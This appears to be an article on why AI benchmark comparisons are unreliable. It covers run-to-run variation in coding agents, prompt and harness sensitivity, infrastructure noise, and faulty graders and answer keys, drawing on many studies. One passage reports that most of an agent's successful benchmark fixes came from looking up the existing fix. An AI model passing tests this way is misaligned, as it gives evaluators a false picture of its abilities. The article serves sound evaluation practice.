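An agent rereads everything it has written and everything its tools have returned, so an early difference between runs affects all its later steps, whereas a different word in a short answer may not matter. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at token 5 with the recommended temperature and token 56 with temperature 0. Across the experiment, runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

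Bjarnason and colleagues followed one such pair in detail. The task was to add a feature to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run proposed to search for the Paginator class, and the other to check Django's source code. The first guessed the right file and searched only there, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

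Partial credit doesn't necessarily smooth out such differences. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software and gave points for each correct result. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company. The check for that client was worth one point out of 33, but the agent then attached the client's invoices and a payment to the wrong kind of record, and lost ten points in all from the mistake.

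### One success, any success or every success

The usual measure of an agent, pass@1, is the probability that it solves a task in a single attempt. Researchers use two other measures to describe consistency. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has solved a task c times in m runs, the estimates for that task are:

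pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent solved a task in four runs out of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and six of them contain no successes, so pass@5 is about 98%. Because only four runs succeeded, no choice of five contains only successes, so pass^5 is zero. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

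For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. The gap between the last two figures, 37 percentage points, is the probability that five runs of a randomly chosen task will include both successes and failures. On more than a third of tasks, then, a tester who watched only one run could have seen either result. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which solved far more tasks, the probability was 27%.

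These figures also show that the agent's success depended on the task as well as on luck. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, at least one of five attempts would succeed 88% of the time, and all five only 0.5% of the time. If luck played no part, all three measures would be 34.4%. The real results fall between these two cases because the agent solved some tasks reliably, never solved others and was inconsistent on the rest.

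The right measure depends on how someone will use the model. A programmer who can easily check the output and try again may care most about pass@k, while a company that lets an agent work unattended needs a high pass^k. Models with similar pass@1 scores can differ widely on pass@k. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 at temperature 0 led DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature by one point on pass@1 and seven points on pass@5.

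### From 500 tasks to 20

Few homemade benchmarks have 500 tasks. If each task is equally random, the standard deviation of the total score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Going from 500 tasks to 20 therefore makes it five times larger, raising it from 1.5 points to about 7.5. If two models that are equally good at those 20 tasks each attempt every task once, they will finish two or more tasks apart about half the time. With a single task, the standard deviation is about 34 points, out of a possible maximum of 50.

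In *STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, five repeats of the same 20 items gave standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 points in the overall score, depending on the model. That is less than the 7.5 points calculated above, but the overall score combined several measures for each item, and the models nearly always failed one of them. The 7.5-point figure is a reasonable guess until repeated runs of the actual test provide a better one.

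By the same arithmetic, repetition also helps on a small test. Nine rounds give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on 20 tasks, the same chance as for a two-point difference on 500. The 20-task test takes only 180 runs per model, but its result applies only to those tasks.

### When the choice of run decides the winner

One task in SaaS-Bench required an agent to process an expense claim. The agent had to approve the claim in one program, record a bill and a payment in another, and log the finished job in a third. Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before each run. Three of the models did the task three times and got these scores out of 1:

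| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Someone who saw only the first runs would conclude that Qwen was far better than Gemini, and someone who saw only the third runs would conclude the opposite. Of the nine ways to pair one run of each, Qwen wins five, Gemini wins one, and three are ties. On another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00, 0.21 and 0.68 in three runs. These cases aren't typical, because Shi and colleagues chose them to illustrate how much scores can vary. But someone who runs each model only once on a single-task benchmark can't tell whether scores on their task vary this much.

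In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models more systematically. They also tested one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with ten reasoning strategies, such as thinking step by step or exploring several lines of thought. They did 30 rounds on each of six benchmarks, which had 50 to 109 questions each, about as many as the most ambitious homemade tests.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between single rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%. Comparing one round of each therefore usually identified the better system, but not reliably. Across the whole suite, the 95% interval around a model's average was typically about five points wide after three rounds, 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after 30, so the first few repeats narrowed it the most.

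Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to make the scores steadier. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. Clearer prompts and more forgiving software for reading the answers raised scores but left the spread about the same. Raising the effort level made runs more expensive but no more consistent. Larger models varied less than smaller ones from the same family. For strategies that search through partial solutions, scoring those partial solutions more accurately also reduced the variation.

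### Tests with stable scores

Some reports describe far less variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six language models built for Arabic speakers, reports results from three runs of each benchmark that differed only in the random seed. Almost 90% of those results had a standard deviation below one point. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the largest benchmarks, such as ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 exam questions.

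Most of that stability comes from the number of questions. The least stable benchmark in the report had 100 questions about long documents, and the next least stable had 180. The 100-question benchmark had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, which by the square-root rule corresponds to 31 points for a single question, close to the 34 for the coding agents. Even the 0.2 points on ArabicMMLU would correspond to about 24 for one question. These figures are rough estimates because each comes from only three rounds, but *MemCode* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its six rounds at temperature 0 stayed within 0.84 points of each other on 1,540 questions about long conversations, and the category with only 96 questions varied most.

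Agents can produce stable totals too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three complete repeats of a test of agents that work with images and tools. The standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and their ranking stayed the same. So one round of a large benchmark can be enough to separate models that are several points apart.

But *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, points out that two rounds can have nearly the same total even though the agent solved different tasks in each. In the rare-disease study, the result changed for 57 patients between two versions that should have ranked diseases identically, although no version's total changed by more than 15 patients. Most of the changes cancelled out, which can't happen in a benchmark with only one task.

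### What makes results unstable

Besides the number of tasks, the variation between runs depends most on how close the model's success rate is to 50%. Two runs of the same task will give different results 50% of the time if the model has a 50% chance of success, 18% of the time if the chance is 90%, and 2% of the time if it is 99%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 short programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Because so few problems had mixed results, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error in estimating a typical model's performance on similar problems by only 14%. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that the reduction would be larger for a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

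In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave 41 university-level data science questions to GPT-4o, an older model, 100 times each. Its scores generally became less stable as the questions got harder. They didn't vary at all on easy questions about preparing data, but on some harder questions about charts and statistical models, it gave fully correct and failed answers almost equally often, so a single run could easily have shown either result.

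People who make homemade benchmarks have good reason to avoid tasks that every model passes or every model fails, but a single run is least reliable on tasks that models only sometimes solve.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task has 12 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of completing all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54%. A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can therefore pass and fail a long task about equally often. Shi and colleagues found the greatest variation on complex tasks that involved several programs, where an early decision could use up most of the steps allowed. Results vary less once tasks are so long or difficult that agents almost always fail. The best agents in SaaS-Bench fully completed fewer than 4% of tasks, so under pass-or-fail grading, most of those tasks would give very stable results but do little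 to show which agent is better.

### What repeated runs cannot show

Even a repeatable result may be a poor guide to other tasks. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of the expense task, while Gemini averaged 0.30 and Qwen 0.53. On the whole benchmark of 106 tasks, however, Doubao and Gemini both scored 27.1%, and Qwen scored 29.9%. More runs of the expense task would have measured the models' performance on it more precisely, but the large gaps between their scores would still have been misleading about the other tasks.

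Repeated runs can also look more consistent than they should. Zhou and colleagues note that their calculations assume independent runs, and that a provider would break this assumption by storing and reusing answers. Ten copies of a stored answer contain no more information than one. Runs from the same afternoon also can't show whether the provider will change the model next month.

Repeating the task does not correct a mistake that affects every run. An ambiguous prompt may cause one model to fail consistently, and a wrong answer key will make the grader reject the right answer every time.

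## Experiments that change the prompt or the test setup

Repeated runs use the same prompt and setup, so they can't show whether another reasonable prompt would change the winner. To find out, researchers keep the models and tasks fixed and change the wording, the harness, the limits or the machine.

### How wording can favour one model

An ambiguous prompt favours the model whose default output is closest to what the tester wanted. If a tester asks for a short summary but wants a single sentence, a model that usually writes one sentence will beat a model that usually writes a paragraph, even if the second would write the better sentence when asked for one.

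Format instructions can also make models score differently for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. They required each move in JSON and counted any reply that broke the format as wrong. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 each solved about 32% of the puzzles, but 9% of Muse's moves were illegal, compared with 0.5% of Luna's. The prompt listed every legal move, and Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can make a move count as illegal, so clearer formatting instructions might have put Muse ahead.

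Adding examples to a prompt can help one model and hurt another. In the same experiment, software added solved puzzles to each model's prompt, choosing ones that the model itself had got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score rose from 26% to 32%, while Luna's fell from 32% to 23%, reversing their order.

A less visible bias comes from using a prompt developed on one model. Someone who has worked with the same model for months has probably reworded their prompt each time it failed, so the final version may work around weaknesses that other models don't have. Lesort and colleagues used software to tune a prompt for each model, then tried each prompt on the other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain of all on Flash Lite but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet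 4.6 than plain handwritten ones.

But tuned prompts often help other models too. In the chess experiment, moving a tuned prompt to another model raised that model's average score in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, also found that gains often carried over, though they were largest on the model used for tuning. An old prompt may put a new model at a disadvantage, but people who run a benchmark shouldn't assume it does.

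### When a new prompt changes the ranking

A prompt that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount does no harm to a comparison. One way to see this is to split a model's score with a given prompt into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + fit

The model effect is how good the model is across prompts, and the prompt effect is how much the prompt helps models in general. The fit, which statisticians call an interaction, is how much better or worse this model does with this prompt than the other parts predict. When two models get the same prompt, the prompt effect cancels:

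A's lead = difference in model effects + difference in fit

Only the fit can change the order. In the invented example below, each score comes from enough tasks and runs that chance hardly matters.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 60% | 45% | +15 |
| Short request with a clear output format | 80% | 65% | +15 |
| Long prompt tuned on model B | 67% | 88% | −21 |
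| Average of the three | 69% | 66% | +3 |
| Each model's best prompt | 80% | 88% | −8 |

Specifying the format raises both scores by 20 points and leaves A's lead unchanged, but the tuned prompt puts B ahead. Averaging the three prompts favors A, as the short request does, but B wins if the tester uses only the tuned prompt or gives each model the prompt that suits it best.

To tell these effects apart, a study has to report both how far scores moved and how well the models' rankings agreed. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, compares six wordings of its prompt in pairs and reports both, averaging the score changes across models. In most comparisons the rankings agreed more than they would by chance, but rankings can do that and still differ substantially. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, so some of the disagreement may have been prediction noise.

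### The first large experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Answer". They tested several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 family, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random formats for each task. Scores with the best and worst formats typically differed by 7.5 percentage points, and in one case by 76.

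Changing the format also changed the rankings. When LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so Sclar and colleagues could not choose one good format for all models.

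Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how rewording a task's instructions affects model rankings. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions and removed faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 240 per task in one group of tasks and 175 in the other. They ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each paraphrase. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

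On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase of the prompt and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose that pair because its rankings differed the most, so most pairs would show a smaller difference. Very small edits could also affect models differently. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

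### How much of this is the grader's fault?

Both experiments used rigid grading. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the permitted answers a model assigned the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most tasks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid grading causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. If a new prompt leads a model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, a rigid grader marks it wrong, and the model seems worse at the task.

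They tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and answer format but not in the questions. They graded the answers first with the usual automatic methods and then with a judge model that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the usual method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and half a point with the judge model.

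The rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. A judge model wasn't needed on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the usual software already recognised equivalent expressions. The rank correlation there was 0.96 with either grader.

This is convincing evidence that rigid grading exaggerated the problem, and a homemade benchmark that searches replies for an exact string is open to the same error. But better grading did not always remove the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, perhaps because models of very different strength keep the same ranks whatever the prompt. People choosing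 between two models of similar strength can't count on the ranking staying the same.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The share of questions with the same verdict every time ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The other questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Some of these changes may have been prediction noise, although the models ran at temperature 0. The changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, but a single-task benchmark has only one question, and its result may depend on the template.

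True-or-false answers are much easier to grade correctly. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, then repeated the questions in about six equivalent wordings. Of 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one rewording wrong for 42%, and DeepSeek V3 for 5%. The type of rewording also affected which model made more errors. Claude Sonnet made more than GPT-4o when the two sides of a comparison were swapped, but fewer when a term was replaced with its definition.

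Thomas and Thomas also found that some paraphrases used in such experiments change the question. They checked 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an existing benchmark, and found four faulty paraphrases. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A model isn't inconsistent if it answers a different question differently, so people who reword a task need to check that the correct answer is still the same.

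When a model judges the answers, the rankings can also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models on a reading test across five wordings of the instructions, and Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. Hua and colleagues got almost identical results from two judge models on ARC-Challenge, but they didn't vary the judge's instructions in that check.

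### How sensitive recent models are

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with changes that ranged from typos to full paraphrases. For each type of change, it took the variant that lowered a model's score most and averaged the loss across benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may overstate its sensitivity at higher effort levels. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

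Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between two nearly tied models is enough to alter the ranking, so this figure can be high even when the changes are small. They ran each model once per prompt, so some of the swaps would probably have happened without any change.

In an essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reports a milder case, in which the open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond across several prompts and temperatures. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings. Epoch AI concludes that wording usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests but can matter a lot for agents.

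How much the prompt matters also depends on the kind of task. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares 58 prompts on a scoring task and reports that the choice of model usually made more difference than the choice of prompt. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), models estimated how hard exam questions were, and for several of them, changing the type of prompt affected results at least as much as switching to another model. A tester can't tell in advance which case applies to their task, but trying a few wordings will give some indication.

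### The same prompt or each model's best prompt

Giving every model the same prompt shows only which model does better with that prompt. That is the right test for someone who can't or won't change the prompt, such as a company that wants to replace the model behind a finished product right away, or a person who types a request once and moves on.

A developer who will spend weeks adapting a prompt has more reason to compare models using each one's best prompt. In the chess experiment, Flash Lite started more than five points behind both Luna and Muse. After tuning, it reached 33.9% and Muse reached 32.7%, while none of the tuning methods raised Luna's average above its original 31.7%. Flash Lite's final lead could be chance on 559 puzzles, but it was no longer behind. With the original prompt, it also cost about a tenth as much per move as either rival, so a developer who compared the models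 only with that prompt might have chosen Luna or Muse and paid far more for no benefit.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, recommend tuning the prompt for each model before choosing among them. They did this for five models from 2024 on eight tasks, five of which came from business software. The models' rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.23, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the exact reverse. On one task, sorting requests to a digital assistant, the order hardly changed. Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each prompt only once, so a second attempt might have produced different rankings.

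Mizrahi and colleagues suggest a third option, the average over many wordings, for people who build models and want them to work for everyone. It also suits a company whose customers phrase requests differently. In the invented table above, A is the better choice for that company, and B is the better choice for the developer who can tune a prompt.

Comparing models on their best prompts is hard because the tester first has to find those prompts. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. Even with 200 maths problems per sample, three different prompts came first for Phi-3-mini across the five samples, although the overall rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.91). Bad prompts reliably stayed near the bottom,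 but the order of the good ones depended on the sample.

The experiment ranked prompts, but the top score among many prompts or many models is partly luck. A fair comparison of two models therefore gives both the same amount of tuning, then scores the chosen prompts on fresh tasks. Du and colleagues also tried penalising prompts whose scores varied between samples, which helped in some of the noisiest cases but sometimes lowered accuracy in the steadier ones.

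Most people who test a new model at home already have a prompt they wrote for their old one. That prompt probably puts the new model at a disadvantage, so a win is stronger evidence than it looks. If the new model loses, the prompt may be the reason, and an hour spent adapting it could change the outcome.

### Harness, tools and limits

Agents raise the same question about the harness, which supplies much of the prompt as well as the tools. Epoch AI found that switching harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Results that Snorkel AI published for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work in a command line, show that this can change the winner:

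| Harness | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2, the same for both | 73.9% ± 2.5 | 66.1% ± 2.7 |
| Each developer's own | 65.8% ± 2.7 | 68.9% ± 2.8 |

Claude's lead in the second row is about the size of the error bars, so it may not be real, but Gemini's large lead has certainly disappeared. A developer's own harness isn't always best for its model. Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points lower in Google's harness, while the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in both.

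A harness can also change which tasks a model does well on without changing its average. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports this for agents that tried to speed up 12 programs, though each agent ran only once per task, so some of the differences may be noise. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can achieve. Someone who will use the model in Claude Code every day should probably test it there.

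The tools a test allows determine what counts as a solution. The company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes on a coding benchmark came from looking up the existing fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' history, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead grew from 12 points to 19.

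The same limit can also lower one model's score without affecting another's, and a tester who looks only at the final scores won't notice. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. But Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble staying within its token limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the testers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

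The effort level can matter more than the choice of model. Daniel Vaughan's *Performance-Optimisation Benchmarks Are Unreliable* cites R. Mehta's study of 90 agent runs, in which moving from "high" to "xhigh" effort raised the share of perfect results from 28% to 89%. The interface through which a program contacts the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on a customer-service test between scores obtained through its own interface and through the standard one that many testers use for every model.

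### Hosting providers and silent updates

Several companies may host the same open model, and they don't all serve it equally well. Epoch AI ran popular open models through different providers and found replies that stopped early, token limits lower than advertised, and requests rejected because of rate limits. One provider never received the effort setting that Epoch AI sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers made more mistakes with newer models than with established ones. People often run homemade tests in the week of a release, so they may be comparing a well-served old model with a badly served new one.

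*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that host gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by 4.8 points on a combination of tests and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam. The exam has only 30 questions, so 9.5 points is about three questions, and part of the gap could be luck.

The serving software used to run a model can change its score without changing its ranking. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that the choice of software often moved a model's accuracy by several points, and in one case by ten. The order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark because most of the models' scores were far apart. A shift of a few points could still change the order of models with similar scores.

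A hosted product can also change without a new model name. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes this as one of three changes that affected different users at different times. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the service that developers use to reach it directly stayed the same. Someone who tested Claude Code in February and a rival in late March would have compared the rival with an outdated version of Claude Code.

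Saved scores therefore can't be reliably compared with new ones after the setup changes. Terminal-Bench now gets a new major version number whenever a prompt, tool, task or resource limit changes, which signals that old runs no longer count and agents must attempt the tasks again. The equivalent for a homemade benchmark is to rerun the old model alongside the new one.

### The machine that runs the test

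The score of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the loosest had no limit. Claude's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

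Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of runs that failed for technical reasons dropped from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points because Claude could use approaches that needed more memory.

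Anthropic gives an example of how a tight memory limit could favour one model over another. In a statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python tools, which works on a powerful machine but uses up the memory on a small one before they write any code. Other models do the calculations with what is already installed. Anthropic didn't test whether memory limits reversed a ranking, but it found that the size of the effect differed between its own models.

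The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below three points on coding-agent leaderboards unless the setups match. Its engineers noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows when it is busy, though they haven't measured this properly. Alternating runs of the two models is an easy precaution that helps keep this variation from favouring one of them.

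Some setups make a task impossible for every model. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that its maintainers revised 28 tasks for version 2.1 to fix unclear instructions, unsuitable resource limits and problems caused by software that had changed since they wrote the tasks. Several tasks that no agent had solved then became solvable. A tester who sees both models fail should check that the task can be done on that machine.

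Hardware matters most when the score is a running time. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of hardware by testing without models. They reran the official solutions to 740 code-optimisation tasks from three benchmarks, each a known improvement to a real program, three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The solutions still met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup in every run for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf.

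SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied the least. Its typical solution changed the running time by only 0.03%, while the measured change varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs. Measurements varied more in the other two benchmarks, but the typical solution cut the running time by more than half, so a variation of a few points rarely mattered. Someone who wants to compare how well two models speed up a program can first time the original several times to learn how large a difference they can detect on their computer.

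## Audits of graders and answer keys

The scores in all these experiments depend on graders, which sometimes reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

### How wrong grades change a comparison

Suppose a model's true success rate is p, and a grader rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. The model's measured score is then:

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

If r and w are the same for two models, the gap between their scores shrinks by a fixed factor:

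measured gap = true gap × (1 − r − w)

A grader that marks 20% of correct answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers correct shrinks every gap between models to 60% of its true size. Models with true success rates of 70% and 50% would score 62% and 50%. The better model still leads on average. By Wang's rule, two models that each succeed about half the time differ on about a quarter of tasks. If the grader's errors are independent, the models' grades will differ on 41% of tasks, and more than half of those differences will be false. Detecting a given true gap then takes about four and a half times as many tasks as it would with an error-free grader.

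A single-task benchmark has no other tasks over which to average out grading errors. If model A's output is right and model B's is wrong, this grader scores A higher 64% of the time, gives a tie 32% of the time and scores B higher 4% of the time.

A grader that makes more errors on one model than on another can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A's true success rate is 70% and model B's is 65%. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 15% of A's right answers and only 5% of B's, perhaps because A formats its answers unusually. A then scores 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and B scores 0.65 × 0.95 = 61.75%. Adding tasks or runs would only make B's false lead look more certain.

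### Right answers in the wrong form

The simplest automatic grader compares a model's answer with a stored one. A question in the benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P, with a fourth ball resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key has √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but PHYBench's grader scored the answer zero because it compares how formulas are written.

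*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks. Physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields and decided whether the question or its answer key, the grader, or the model was at fault.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
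| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The model itself made only 19 of the 308 errors. That share doesn't apply to physics questions in general, because on the first four benchmarks the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt.

PHYBench's grading errors lowered some models' scores more than others'. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the experts removed the faulty questions and a judge model graded the rest, both scored about 90%. If about 90% of their answers were correct originally, the first grader had rejected about half of Gemini's correct answers and about 70% of GPT's. The experts removed only questions that GPT had failed, which favoured GPT, but they removed just 13 of 100, too few to explain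 why a 20-point gap disappeared.

One way to avoid such errors is to ask for a numerical answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. Many of the answers were formulas, so they specified values for the quantities in them, which turned each formula into a number that a program could check. They considered using a judge model to compare formulas but decided it would add errors of its own.

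A question with a numerical answer can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two prompts that did not specify a convention, so they had to accept more than one answer. Someone writing a homemade test can easily make the same mistake by not specifying the units, the rounding or what counts as the first day of a period.

### Errors in the answer key

Even easy questions often have wrong answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of which researchers had largely retired because models scored so well on them. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the key.

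In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, 30 of 300 questions were faulty. In one, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags of cookies they have, but the answer key gives 2. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the detailed count lists 27 faulty questions out of 300, though the summary gives 5%. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

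The remaining failures were real errors by the models. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. This consistent weakness had stayed hidden because people dismissed the last few per cent of errors on these benchmarks as noise.

Benchmarks written by experts have the same problem. Of the 202 HLE-Physics questions that Ansari and colleagues tested, 86 (43%) were faulty. Removing them and correcting the evaluation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%. A CritPt question about the lowest energy of a magnetic system doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two energies differ by a factor of four. A model that chooses a different convention from the one in the answer key fails even if its physics is correct.

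When a strong model disagrees with a homemade answer key, the key may well be wrong, because leading models can now find errors in experts' own solutions. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had written the problems and found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra, whose final score was 49 out of 50.

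These audits mostly started from answers that a grader had rejected. This is efficient, but it misses questions where the model's answer and the key contain the same error. It can also bias a comparison, because rechecking only the losing model's rejected answers can raise its score but never lower it.

On a single-task benchmark, a wrong answer key can rank worse models above better ones. A model passes only by making the same mistake as the key's author, so a better model will usually fail more often.

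### Program tests that are too strict or too weak

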